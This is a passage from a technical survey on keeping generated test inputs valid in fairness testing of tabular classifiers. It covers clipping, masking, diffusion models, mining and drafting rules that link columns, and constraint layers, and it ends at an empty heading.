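Rejection also discards more of the rows based on people near the bounds. With the noise in this example, half of the changes to a 17-year-old's age would put it below the minimum of 17, while no change to a 52-year-old's age would leave the range. A tester who starts equally often from both people would end up with twice as many rows based on the 52-year-old. This imbalance is a problem when testing for age discrimination, or when testing how a model treats any group with many members near a limit.

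Some spikes at a bound are valid. In Adult, 90 is a top code for age, so clipping 93 to 90 matches how the Census Bureau recorded real people of that age. The minimum of 17 is not a code for younger ages, so clipping a 12-year-old to 17 creates an applicant out of someone who should not be in the table. Mueller and colleagues describe a real spike as a fixed probability of one exact value, mixed with a smooth distribution for the rest. To check whether a spike is real, the tester can compare the share of values at each bound in the real and generated rows. A spike that appears only in the generated rows probably comes from clipping.

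### Masking forbidden changes in advance

Masking prevents invalid choices, so nothing needs repair afterwards. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek et al., 2026) uses it to generate counterfactual explanations. Its generator changes one column at a time, first picking the column and then a new value from that column's allowed set. Each option has a score, and before each pick the program sets the scores of forbidden options to minus infinity. Those options then get a probability of zero when the program converts the scores into probabilities.

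The mask can fix a column completely, allow it to move in only one direction, or stop the generator from changing the same column twice. On Adult, CounterFlowNet met all of its limits on the direction of change, while four rival methods met between 46 and 98 percent of theirs. Furman and colleagues also tested masks added only after training. With the strictest set of limits, which fixed sex, race, native country and marital status and allowed age and education only to increase, 97 percent of the explanations still changed the model's prediction, compared with 99 percent after retraining with the same limits. Fairness testers can therefore fix the protected column during the search, or rule out an ambiguous category, without retraining the generator.

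CounterFlowNet needs a finite list of options, so it divides each numeric column into 64 bins of equal width between the smallest and largest training values. It uses the centre of the chosen bin as the new value. For ages 17 to 90, the lowest centre is 17.57 and the highest is 89.43. After rounding, the generator could change someone's age to 18 or 89 but never to 17 or 90. It would also be unable to produce some ages in between, because there are 74 whole-number ages and only 64 bins.

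The effect is larger in columns with a wide range. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation raises a man's original capital gain of 781 to 7,031. These values are the centres of the first and fifth bins between 0 and 99,999. The man probably had no capital gain until the conversion to bins and back gave him one. A tester can prevent this by keeping the exact original value in every column that the generator leaves unchanged, and by treating 0 as a separate option.

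The same man has never married and is listed as "Other-relative". Both explanations in the paper change his relationship to "Wife" but leave his sex as "Male". A mask that covers one column at a time cannot prevent this combination.

### Making the same change to both rows

During the search, the unprotected columns must stay identical in the two rows of a pair. If the man's weekly hours go from 45 to 46 while the woman's stay at 45, a difference in the model's decisions could come from the extra hour. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* states this requirement, and ADF applies the same perturbation to both rows. It calculates the gradient for each row and changes a column only if the two gradients have the same sign for that column.

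Clipping keeps the rows matched as long as both have the same limits, because equal values stay equal after clipping. Separate limits for each group can break the match. If a schema capped women's salaries at 50,000 and men's at 80,000, clipping a shared salary of 60,000 would lower only the woman's. The model might then refuse her because of the lower salary, and the tester would record sex discrimination that the schema had caused.

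Redrawing has a similar risk, because two separate random draws will usually give different values. The safest procedure is to perturb and repair one row, then copy it and change the protected attribute in the copy. If the method also adjusts dependent columns, it should do so after copying, so that every difference within the pair is deliberate.

Du and Chen deliberately relax this requirement. Their method, CausalFT, uses the training data to estimate which unprotected column is most strongly tied to the protected one, and lets the two rows differ in both. All other columns still receive the same perturbation. CausalFT improved the generators it worked with in 93 percent of 1,296 test cases, finding up to 420 more discriminatory rows. These findings are harder to interpret, however, because if two rows differ in both age and marital status, the model may be responding to marital status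 alone. An auditor could rerun each pair with only the protected attribute changed and report the two counts separately.

### Numbers and categories in recent generators

Many current methods begin with numbers and deal with categories afterwards. Du and Chen convert every column to whole-number codes. In the wider literature on attacks, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* found that 13 of 19 gradient-based methods were adapted from image methods. Researchers usually adapted the image methods by adding a repair step or a penalty for breaking a rule. A penalty only discourages invalid values, so the tester still has to check the final row.

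Newer generative models more often treat numeric and categorical columns differently from the start. Many are diffusion models, which learn to generate data by reversing a process that gradually destroys it. In numeric columns, this process adds random noise. Noise would turn a category into a value between categories, so these models instead swap the category for a random one or hide it, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) explains.

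TabDDPM, a widely used model from 2023, perturbs categories by swapping them. At each step it keeps the current category with probability 1 − β and otherwise draws one at random from the column's list. With six categories and β = 0.1, the category stays the same about 92 percent of the time, because the random draw sometimes picks it again. To generate a row, the model starts from random categories and reverses these steps. *Constrained Tabular Diffusion for Finance* (2026) describes a model that similarly handles numbers and categories separately, removing noise from the numbers and drawing each category from predicted probabilities.

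*CDMD* (Ketata, Schambach and Günnemann, 2026) instead replaces more and more categories with a mask symbol until none are left, and trains a model to fill them in again. The model normally keeps a value once it has filled it in, although the sampler can occasionally mask it again. It calculates probabilities only for the options in each column's own list, so it cannot put a country in the occupation column. This guarantees the atomic constraints for categories, but not for numbers. CDMD defines the domain of every numeric column as the whole real line, which doesn't rule out an age of 93 or 42.7, so the tester still has to round and clip the numbers.

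Some methods also need gradients for the categories, because they steer the generated row towards a particular decision. In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) temporarily allow blends of categories, using a formula called Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise to the category scores and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. The temperature setting controls how close the shares are to a single category. Without the noise, probabilities of (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) stay the same at a temperature of 1 and become about (0.79, 0.21, 0.01) at 0.1. Lower temperatures bring the result closer to a real category but make the gradients less stable, so Zhang and colleagues start high and reduce the temperature gradually. At the end they choose the category with the largest share. The model's earlier predictions were for blends of categories, so the final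 row needs a fresh prediction.

Fixed columns also need special handling in a diffusion model. If the generator restores a person's original values at every step, it mixes exact values with noisy ones, and the values in the finished row may be inconsistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues therefore add as much noise to the fixed columns as to the others and restore the original values only at the last step.

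A row can be invalid even when every category in it is valid. Dahal and Kacker adapted TabDDPM to change a person's recorded sex by adding noise to the row, then removing the noise conditioned on the new sex. They checked the resulting rows against rules mined from the data. On the Adult dataset, 82.8 percent of the rows satisfied the rules when only sex changed, and 62 percent did when both sex and race changed.

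## Why rules that link columns are harder, and how to find them

The values in a row can each be within their column's limits and still contradict each other. Repairing such a row is harder than clipping a number to its limit, because changing one column can make another wrong. Before making the repair, the tester also has to find the rules that link the columns, and few datasets list them.

### The main forms

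Most cross-feature constraints take one of five forms. In each row on the right, every value is valid in its own column.

| Form | Example of a rule | Row that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Implication | If a bank has never contacted a client before, the result of its previous campaign is "unknown" | never contacted, previous result "success" |
| Duplicate columns | education and education-num give the same level | HS-grad, 10 |
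| Ordering | delivery is no earlier than the order | ordered 5 May, delivered 2 May |
| Sum | total debt is mortgage debt plus credit card debt | 90,000 plus 5,000, total 80,000 |
| Conditional range | a student is at most 35 years old | student, aged 50 |

The bank and student rules come from a marketing dataset that Ben-Tov and colleagues used, and the debt rule comes from *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*. The delivery example is from *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026), which also describes rules that multiply columns, such as a subtotal that equals unit price times quantity, and rules that allow several options. For example, a shop might deliver a paid digital order only by email, download or app.

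Some of these rules are hard, meaning they allow no exceptions. For example, total debt equals the sum of its parts by definition. Other rules are soft, meaning a small share of the data can break them. The student rule, which in its full form also requires students to be single, is soft, and 0.2 percent of the bank's clients break it. A 50-year-old can enroll at a university, so a tester who treated the rule as hard would discard older students from a test for age discrimination.

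Some columns are linked even though neither determines the other. *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (Glock, Wöß and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Austrian postcode 4232 covers nine municipalities and that Vienna has 23 postcodes. But a Linz postcode with Vienna as the city is still an error, so the rule has to list the valid pairs.

### How often column checks miss a broken rule

Column checks would pass all 256 combinations of Adult's two education columns, although only 16 of them match.

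Even a generator that usually satisfies each rule will often break at least one. If it meets each of ten independent rules 80 percent of the time, it meets all ten only about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). For 90 percent of rows to pass all ten, each rule would need a success rate of about 99 percent. Rules that share columns are not independent, so with an 80 percent success rate per rule, the true share of valid rows could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent.

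Generators trained on real data still break these rules. Zhao and colleagues trained four generators on seven public datasets and measured how often the generated rows broke rules before any repair. In the five datasets with equations, an average of 98 to 100 percent of rows broke at least one equation. The averages ranged from 2 to 66 percent for rules between categories and from 0 to 78 percent for linear inequalities. Equations are probably broken most often because a generated number must equal one exact value, while an inequality allows a range.

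### One broken row and its repairs

Suppose a table records age, years of education and years of work experience. If people start school at six and start work after finishing their education, then:

experience ≤ age − education − 6

This is only a rough rule, since many students work. Education here means years of schooling, whereas education-num in the Adult dataset is a code for the level.

A search produces a person aged 20 with 16 years of education and 5 years of experience. Each value is ordinary, but the rule allows at most 20 − 16 − 6 = −2 years of experience. Lowering experience alone therefore cannot work, because its range starts at 0. Several other repairs do:

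| Repair | Age | Education | Experience | Person described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise age | 27 | 16 | 5 | graduate with five years of work |
| Cut education | 20 | 9 | 5 | worker who left school at 15 |
| Raise age, lower experience | 22 | 16 | 0 | new graduate |
| Change all three | 22 | 14 | 2 | worker with two years of college |

The row is seven years short, and any split of those seven years between the three columns fixes it, as long as experience falls by no more than five. In whole years there are 33 such splits, and all of them change the row by seven years in total, so the tester cannot choose between them by adding up the changes. Minimising squared distance would mean changing one column by three years and the other two by two years each. But that treats a year of school as equal to a year of age, and different weights would produce a different row.

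The choice of repair can affect the test, because a lender's model might approve the 27-year-old graduate and refuse the 20-year-old who left school at 15. If the test concerns age discrimination, the search shouldn't change age, so the repair has to cut education by at least two years.

A repair that satisfies one rule can also break another. Suppose the person is a teacher, and a second rule requires teachers to have at least 16 years of education. A program that handles one rule at a time might cut education to 9 to satisfy the first rule, raise it back to 16 to satisfy the second, and repeat this forever. Raising the age to 27 satisfies both, but the program can find that repair only by considering the rules together.

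Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of interference in basketball statistics, where equations and inequalities share columns. When their program repaired the inequalities first and the equations second, it left broken inequalities in 24 of 36 runs. Repairing the equations first and then holding their columns fixed left no broken inequalities.

### Gaps between valid rows

If two rows satisfy the experience rule, so does every point on the line between them. A set of rows with this property is called convex. Linear inequalities always produce convex sets as long as the columns can hold fractions, and standard methods can then find the nearest valid row efficiently.

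Many other rules produce sets of valid rows that are not convex, so the average of two valid rows can be invalid. For example, the total repayment in a loan table might have to equal the monthly payment times the number of months. Payments of 100 for 10 months total 1,000, and payments of 200 for 20 months total 4,000. Averaging these two rows gives a payment of 150 for 15 months with a total of 2,500, but the correct total is 2,250.

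Valid inputs can also form separate groups. If a benefit is open only to people under 18 or over 65, changing a recipient's age from 17 to 66 one year at a time produces an invalid record at every age in between. A record of a 40-year-old recipient could be repaired by changing the age to 17, changing it to 66 or removing the benefit, and each repair would describe a very different person.

Adult's two education columns are an extreme case. In a row with HS-grad and 9, changing only one of these values always breaks the rule. A search that changes one column at a time, as Aequitas does, therefore cannot reach another education level without producing an invalid row. Changing both columns at once avoids the problem, if the tester knows they are linked.

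### Why there is no fast method for every case

Implications and either-or rules can combine into a much harder problem. Suppose every column in a table is yes or no, and every rule has a form such as "the person is employed, or is retired, or does not receive a pension". Deciding whether any row meets all the rules at once is called the satisfiability problem. With 40 columns there are about 1.1 trillion possible rows, and each extra column doubles the number. Programs called solvers avoid trying most of them, but no known method is fast for every set of rules. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so such a method would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems for which none is known.

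Finding the nearest valid row is at least as hard as deciding whether any valid row exists, because a program that could always find the nearest one would also show whether one exists. A fairness tester usually starts from a real person's row, so at least one valid row exists. But when the tester fixes some values, such as a new protected attribute and the original age, they must again determine whether the other columns can be filled in validly.

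This theory concerns the worst case. A solver will often handle a table of 14 columns and a few dozen rules quickly, but this isn't guaranteed. Even linear inequalities have no general guarantee of a fast solution once columns must hold whole numbers. Zhao and colleagues let whole-number columns take fractional values when they repair inequalities, so a tester using their method would still have to round the results and check the rules again.

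*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* reviewed 53 studies and found that 38 enforced column limits, but only 28 enforced relations between columns. It suggests complexity as the likely reason for the difference. Only 13 studies enforced both kinds of rule and also kept unchangeable columns fixed.

### Rules from experts and codebooks

Of the 19 studies in the review that enforce explicit rules, 14 used rules written by hand and five extracted rules automatically, one with some manual inspection. Thirteen studies, including some of these 19, used implicit methods, most commonly generative models that learn the relations from data.

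A codebook is the best place to start because it explains why two columns are linked. For example, the "not applicable" code in the American Community Survey's column on giving birth gives the tester a hard rule linking that column with sex and age. When a formal record definition exists, software can generate some of the rules from it. Tian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Application of openEHR archetypes to automate data quality rules*, did this for a Chinese hospital, using standard definitions of its electronic health records.

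Experts can add rules that no document states, but Glock and colleagues note that they often overlook essential ones when a dataset is large or complex. Experts can also mistake a pattern for a rule. One of the four handwritten rules for the bank data says that administrative workers have a secondary education. Every row that Ben-Tov and colleagues checked satisfied it, yet a university graduate can take an administrative job. A tester who enforced this rule would never see how the model treats such a person.

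### Mining rules from the data

Frequent-pattern mining looks for combinations that occur often and consistently. To test the rule "if education is HS-grad, education-num is 9", a program first calculates the share of all rows that have HS-grad, which is the rule's support. It then calculates the share of those rows that have a different education-num. Zhao and colleagues accept a rule between categories if its support is at least 0.5 percent and no more than 0.5 percent of the rows it covers break it.

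In Adult's training file, 0.5 percent is 163 people, so a rule about only the 51 people with a Preschool education would fail, no matter how consistent their records were. A single rule listing the codes for all 16 education levels would pass because it covers everyone.

Denial constraints can express more kinds of rule. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all be true together. For one row, it might be:

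not (education = HS-grad and education-num ≠ 9)

Mining programs usually compare two rows instead. With a prime marking the second row, the same link becomes:

not (education = education′ and education-num ≠ education-num′)

This means that no two people with the same education level have different codes. The rule covers all 16 levels without naming any. *How and Why False Denial Constraints are Discovered* (Martin, de Almeida and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from tax records, where nobody has a lower salary but a higher tax rate than another person in the same state.

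The number of possible constraints is enormous. As *EviDC* (2026) explains, a categorical column allows two comparisons, equal and not equal, while a numeric column allows six, including "less than" and "at least". Adult's eight categorical and six numeric columns give 52 conditions even if each column is compared only with itself. These conditions can be combined in about 4.5 quadrillion ways, although many of the combinations are contradictory or redundant. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared each column only with itself because the running time of their mining program, FastADC, grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

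A tester can still apply a rule about two rows to a single synthetic row by comparing it with real ones. Checking 5,000 rules against every row in Adult's training file would take about 163 million comparisons per synthetic row. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore ranked the rules, favouring short ones with good support and few violations. For each rule they kept, they compared synthetic rows only with the real rows that fitted the rule best.

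### Scoring a set of rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a rule set by two properties. Let X be the set of all rows that can really occur, and T the set of rules:

- T is complete if every row in X satisfies T;
- T is sound if every row that satisfies T is in X.

A set of rules is complete if it accepts every real person, and sound if it rejects every impossible one. Neither score is very useful alone, because an empty set of rules is perfectly complete and a set that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

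Nobody can list every row in X, so Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate both properties. For completeness, they calculate the share of real rows not used in mining that satisfy every rule. For soundness, they start with real rows that pass and change each one to break a handwritten rule. For example, they might take a client whom the bank had never contacted and change the previous result to "success". The soundness score is the share of these altered rows that the mined rules reject.

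They tested several rule sets on 1,500 rows of the bank data. The F1 score combines completeness (c) and soundness (s) as 2cs/(c + s).

| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
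| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% | 25.2% |

Valiant's algorithm, an older method, starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that any training row breaks. In the version tested here, each rule lists one value per column, and a row satisfies it by matching at least one of those values. These rules are so easy to satisfy that even 51,000 of them rejected few of the altered rows.

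The medium set of denial constraints has the best balance, but it would be a poor filter for a fairness test. It rejects 11.7 percent of real bank clients, although each rule tolerates exceptions in at most 1 percent of the training data, because the exceptions add up over 5,000 rules. On Adult, the chosen set has a completeness of 84.7 percent, so it rejects about 15 percent of real people. An auditor would need to know who these people are, since unusual people are the most likely to break a rule based on common patterns.

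The soundness score is also less certain than it looks, because it is based on four handwritten rules. One is just a two-way version of another, and one is the doubtful rule about administrative workers. A mined set could score well and still miss every rule the experts had not thought of.

### False rules and missed rules

A combination may be missing from a table by chance. If one person in 1,000 has it, a random sample of 1,000 people will include nobody with it about 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 people, the chance falls to about 0.005 percent. But a mining program tests a huge number of combinations, and many are much rarer than one in 1,000.

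False rules are most likely for small groups. One country appears in only one row of Adult's training file, so at least 13 of the 14 occupations never appear with it. A program that set no minimum number of rows for inferring a rule could record 13 false rules about which jobs people from that country cannot have. If it enforced those rules, a test for discrimination by national origin could compare people from that country with others in at most one occupation.

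Martin and colleagues ran five mining programs on six datasets and compared the output with rules that experts had confirmed. The share of false rules was rarely below 95 percent. They explain that the programs combine unrelated conditions until no pair of rows, or almost none, meets them all. One such false rule, mined from 15,000 tax records, combined conditions on gender, phone number, city, marital status, tax rate and several other columns. If the conditions were unrelated, a random pair of people would meet them all with a probability of 5.9 in a billion. The sample has about 112 million pairs, so there is a 51 percent chance that none of them would.

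Strict mining also misses true rules. Suppose that every city in a table belongs to one state, but one record has the wrong state. The program will reject the rule that city determines state, because two rows list the same city with different states. It may then accept a narrower rule, that people with the same city and first name have the same state, if nobody else shares the first name in the faulty record.

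To avoid this, many programs look for soft rules, which allow a few exceptions. Livshits, Heidari and Ilyas (2020) argue in *Approximate Denial Constraints* that this tolerance helps with faulty data, with rules that are generally correct, and with overly specific rules. But it also produces false rules. In the tax data, two random people live in the same state 1.9 percent of the time and differ in gender half the time. Only about 0.9 percent of pairs do both and so break the rule that a person's state determines their gender. A program that tolerates violations in 1 percent of pairs therefore accepts this false rule.

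A higher tolerance can even increase the number of false rules. Martin and colleagues imagine three unrelated conditions that each hold for 10 percent of pairs. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the program accepts one false rule that combines all three. At 1 percent it accepts three, one for each combination of two conditions.

Allowing exceptions to rules can remove an entire group from a fairness test. Only 0.8 percent of the people in Adult's training file are in the race category Other, so a program that allows exceptions in 1 percent of all rows could accept the rule that nobody belongs to this category. It is safer to measure exceptions as a share of the rows a rule covers, as Zhao and colleagues do for rules between categories, and to examine every rule that mentions a small group.

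Martin and colleagues propose a stricter test, which checks whether the conditions in a rule are statistically related. If removing a condition doesn't change how likely the remaining ones are, the condition is irrelevant and the rule fails. In the city example, the first name is irrelevant, so the program would reject the narrower rule. The new test cut the number of mined rules outside the experts' lists by more than 95 percent. It also found some apparently true rules that the experts had missed.

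A statistical test cannot confirm a rule that the data would rarely break even if the rule were false. Suppose two values each occur in 0.5 percent of Adult's training rows and cannot occur together. If they were unrelated, we would still expect only about 0.8 rows with both, and there would be about a 44 percent chance of seeing none. A program that requires strong evidence will therefore miss the rule, and one that accepts weak evidence will find it along with many false rules that look the same in the data. More data would help, but a codebook could settle the question immediately.

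### Drafting rules with language models

Language models can use the meaning of column names, which mining programs ignore. Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025), in *LLM-TabLogic*, gave a model the names and descriptions of columns and asked which were logically connected. They report over 90 percent accuracy on tables they had not used to design the prompts. One of these, Adult, is so widely discussed that its columns may have been described in the model's training data, so their private purchasing dataset is a better test of how a model would handle a lender's own table.

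Asking a model for the rules once is often not enough. *Mixed-Type Relational Database Synthesis with Graph-Prompted Language Model* (2026) warns that a model asked to list every rule may return an incomplete and inaccurate set. Zhao and colleagues compared a simple and a full version of the process using two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In the simple version, each model drafted its rules in one attempt. In the full version, the model received column descriptions, summary statistics and 100 sample rows, and wrote each rule in a form that a program could run and test on the whole table. If a rule failed, the model received up to 20 rows that broke it and could revise the rule up to three times. The whole process ran for three rounds.

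Zhao and colleagues then tested the accepted rules on new rows, half of them valid and half altered to break a known rule. The table gives the share of violations that the rules caught.

| Type of rule | Known rules | GPT-5.6 Luna, one attempt | GPT-5.6 Luna, full version | Claude Sonnet 5, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 5, full version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 12 | 95.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 99.6% |
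| Linear inequalities | 17 | 68.4% | 83.3% | 63.3% | 91.9% |
| Rules between categories | 13 | 44.2% | 97.4% | 44.2% | 96.3% |

The gain for categories is the most useful for fairness testing, because so many of the columns are categorical. The evidence is fairly narrow, because each type of rule was tested on one dataset, with good column descriptions. The full version also had more attempts, so checking against the data does not explain the whole improvement. Checking clearly helped, though, because on a dataset of news articles the number of accepted rules fell from about 46 to 19 when the model was no longer shown the rows that broke its draft rules.

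Glock and colleagues tested a different task, in which smaller models wrote a rule from a row containing an error. They scored each rule on whether it flagged the faulty value in that row without flagging correct values. The average F1 score was 0.66, ranging from 0.4 for contradictions between columns to 0.87 for unwanted extra text within a value. Telling the model which column was wrong and what kind of error it contained raised the average by 0.33 compared with showing it only the faulty row.

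A drafted rule can look precise and have no clear basis. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) includes a sample rule requiring that, in a breast cancer dataset, the normal nucleoli score be lower than the mitoses score. These scores describe different features of a cell sample, and there is no obvious reason one should always be lower. Testing the rule on the full table would show whether the patients' records follow it.

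Even a rule that passes this test may not belong in a fairness audit. Zhao and colleagues warn that discovered rules can encode historical bias and need review by someone who knows the field. If an employer had never promoted a woman to manager, the rule "if sex is Female, occupation is not manager" would have wide support and no exceptions, and the two columns would be statistically related. Enforcing it would remove every female manager from the audit, so the auditor should leave it out.

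## Making generated inputs obey rules that link columns

A generator can produce rows that break a rule even after the tester has written the rule down. The tester can discard those rows, repair them, or build a generator that rarely or never produces them. These methods take different amounts of work, and only some of them guarantee a valid row. The examples below reuse the person aged 20 with 16 years of education and 5 years of experience, who breaks the rule experience ≤ age − education − 6 by seven years.

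### Generating rows and rejecting the invalid ones

Rejection works with any rules that a program can check. The tester generates rows and discards any that break a rule, until there are enough valid ones. If a share v of the generated rows is invalid, each valid row takes 1/(1 − v) attempts on average, which is two attempts when half the rows are invalid and 100 when 99 percent are.

In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) measured the share of invalid rows for five generators on five real datasets. More than half of the rows were invalid in 13 of the 25 combinations. On House, a dataset of house prices, all five generators produced only invalid rows, and rejection sampling had not produced a sample after 24 hours. On the other four datasets, rejection sampling took 2.5 to 22 times as long as generating rows without checks.

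Rejection skews the sample here too, and rules that link columns can skew it much more than limits on single columns do. Suppose a generator draws education uniformly from 0 to 20 years and experience uniformly from 0 to 40. For a 20-year-old, only 120 of the 861 combinations are valid, or 14 percent. For a 60-year-old, 840 are valid, or 98 percent. A tester who starts with equal numbers of both would end up with seven times as many 60-year-olds. The tester can correct this by generating rows until each age group has its planned number.

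### Repairing columns in a fixed order

A repair keeps the row and changes some of its values. The simplest version goes through the columns once and clips each value to the range that the earlier columns allow. This fails on the example when the order is age, education, experience, because the program keeps the age and education, which leave no valid value for experience.

Zhao and colleagues order their repairs by type of rule:

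1. For a rule between categories, the program keeps the determining column and replaces the dependent value with a permitted one. If there are several, it picks one at random, in the proportions found in the real data.
2. For an equation, it recalculates one column from the others. A language model writes the code for this, and the program tests the code on the whole real table before using it.
3. For linear inequalities, it adjusts the remaining numeric columns together, without touching any column that appears in an equation.

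After the repair, no row broke any rule that the program had accepted and could apply. On four of the seven datasets, models trained on the repaired rows and tested on real ones did better, on average, than models trained on the unrepaired rows. On the other three, the average score fell by at most 0.042. The third step could still fail if every column in an inequality also appears in an equation, so a tester should check the finished rows against the full list of rules.

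The direction of a category rule matters in a fairness test. If the rule is that relationship determines sex, the first step changes a female Husband back to male, which undoes the tester's flip. If the rule is that sex determines which relationships are possible, the program changes the relationship instead.

### Constraint layers for linear rules

A constraint layer is a final step in a neural generator that adjusts each row to meet a list of rules. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for linear inequalities. It handles columns in a fixed order, but first works out which values in earlier columns would leave no valid value for a later one.

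Their example has two columns and two rules, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5. The layer will correct x₁ first, so before it receives any rows it combines the rules to remove x₂. Since x₂ must be above 5 and x₁ must be at least x₂, x₁ must also be above 5. The layer then corrects each row in turn:

- In the row (7, 3), the 7 is above 5 and stays. The second value must be above 5 and at most 7, so 3 becomes 5.1. The extra 0.1 is there because the rule requires strictly more than 5.
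- In the row (3, 3), the first value becomes 5.1. The second must now be above 5 and at most 5.1, so it becomes 5.1 as well.

Without the derived rule, the layer would have kept the first 3, leaving no possible value for the second column. The correction is ordinary clipping, except that the bounds depend on the values already chosen.

The same procedure repairs the 20-year-old. Experience cannot be negative, so the experience rule implies education ≤ age − 6. In the order age, education, experience, the layer keeps the age, cuts education from 16 to 14 and then has to cut experience to 0. Other orders give other people:

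| Order of correction | Age | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| age, education, experience | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| age, experience, education | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| education, experience, age | 27 | 16 | 5 |

All three results are optimal in the paper's sense that no other valid row is at least as close to the original in every column. This is a weaker condition than being the nearest row overall. Stoian and colleagues choose an order that protects the columns their generator models best, but a fairness tester would do better to protect the columns that matter to the test.

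The layer can still change a column that is put first. If the 20-year-old is a teacher and teachers need at least 16 years of education, the derived rule is age ≥ 22, and the layer raises the age to 22. In a test for age discrimination, the tester should therefore fix the age before deriving the other rules. If no valid row is left, as here, the tester has to either change the occupation or drop the row.

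Stoian and colleagues tested the layer with five generators on six datasets, each with 4 to 31 rules. Without the layer, more than half of the rows were invalid in 16 of the 30 combinations, and one generator produced only invalid rows on LCLD, a dataset of loans. Every row was valid with the layer, which added at most 0.03 seconds per 1,000 rows in all but one case. In theory, the number of derived rules can grow exponentially when many rules share columns, but this did not happen in the experiments.

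The layer's effect on downstream accuracy depended on when it was added. Classifiers were trained on the synthetic rows and tested on real ones, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Training with the layer in place raised the average F1 for four of the five generators, by up to 0.065. Adding the layer to an already trained generator changed the average F1 by no more than 0.005 in either direction. An auditor can therefore add the layer to an existing generator without retraining it and still guarantee that the generated rows obey the rules.

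### Constraint layers for either-or rules

Linear inequalities cannot express a rule with separate valid regions, such as the benefit open only to people under 18 or over 65. Stoian and Giunchiglia's Disjunctive Refinement Layer (DRL) accepts any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". For a single column, it moves an invalid value to the nearest edge of a valid region. A 41-year-old recipient is 24 years from 17 and 25 years from 66, so the layer changes the age to 17. It changes a 42-year-old's age to 66, which is now the closer edge. Both results are valid, but ages that differed by one year now differ by 49, so a tester should check how far each repair has moved a row.

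With several columns, DRL again removes them one at a time to derive hidden rules, then corrects the row in a single pass. One rule for House is that a home in ZIP code 98004 or 98005 costs more than $400,000. If the layer corrects the ZIP code first, a $300,000 home in 98004 keeps its ZIP code and gets a higher price. If it corrects the price first, the home keeps its price and its ZIP code changes to the nearest permitted number. Choosing the nearest number treats a postal label as a quantity, so for a rule like this the layer should correct the category first.

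The table shows the results for TVAE, one of the five generators. The linear layer in this comparison enforced only the rules it could express. House has no F1 score because its task is to predict a number.

| Dataset | Invalid rows, no layer | Invalid rows, linear layer | Invalid rows, DRL | F1, no layer | F1, rejection | F1, DRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0% | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.835 |
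| CCS | 16.9% | 8.4% | 0% | 0.325 | 0.024 | 0.467 |
| LCLD | 10.3% | 5.8% | 0% | 0.185 | 0.237 | 0.189 |
| Heloc | 44.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.731 |
| House | 100% | 13.0% | 0% | – | – | – |

Across all five generators, DRL raised the F1 score in 19 of 20 comparisons with the unconstrained version, while rejection lowered it in 17 of 20. DRL scored higher than the linear layer in 13 of 20. These scores measure how useful the rows are for training a model, which is not quite what an auditor needs to know, but they suggest that the corrections leave most of the data's structure intact.

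Neither layer can enforce a rule that multiplies columns, such as total repayment = monthly payment × number of months. Both also treat the values in every column as real numbers. The repaired values for the 20-year-old were whole numbers because the rule only adds and subtracts whole years. With other rules, the tester has to round the values and check the row again.

### Adding a penalty to the search

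A search can also add a penalty for breaking the rules to the score it minimises. Suppose the tester lets only education change, and the score is the square of the years changed plus a weight λ times the number of years by which the row still breaks the rule. With λ = 10, cutting education by seven years satisfies the rule and scores 49. Cutting it by five years leaves the row two years short but scores 25 + 20 = 45, so the search returns an invalid row. A weight of 14 or more would fix this case, but the right weight depends on the row and on everything else in the score, so a penalty doesn't guarantee a valid row.

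Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, use a penalty to generate counterfactual explanations without anyone having to write rules. RealAC divides each column into bins and calculates the mutual information of each pair of columns, which measures how much knowing one value tells you about the other:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The penalty is the average difference between this figure in the original rows and in the generated ones. Other terms in the score reward changing the model's prediction and staying close to the original row. The user can also freeze columns, which RealAC keeps unchanged by copying their original values into the finished row. The penalty encourages generated rows to preserve the links between columns but doesn't guarantee it.

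Mutual information measures the strength of a link between columns but not its form. If a generator gave every HS-grad in the Adult dataset the code for Bachelors, and vice versa, the mutual information between the two education columns would not change. Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. In one of their synthetic datasets, two columns always add up to 100, and they say the penalty is not enough to preserve this sum.

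On the Adult dataset with four columns removed, 98.1 percent of RealAC's explanations changed the prediction. RealAC scored 0.838 for preserving links between columns, compared with 0.773 for the best of the other methods, but it moved rows further from their original values than any of them. It needs gradients from the model, so it works with neural networks but not with decision trees. A fairness tester could use a penalty like RealAC's to steer a search towards sensible rows, then repair or reject any that still break a rule.

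### Using a constraint solver

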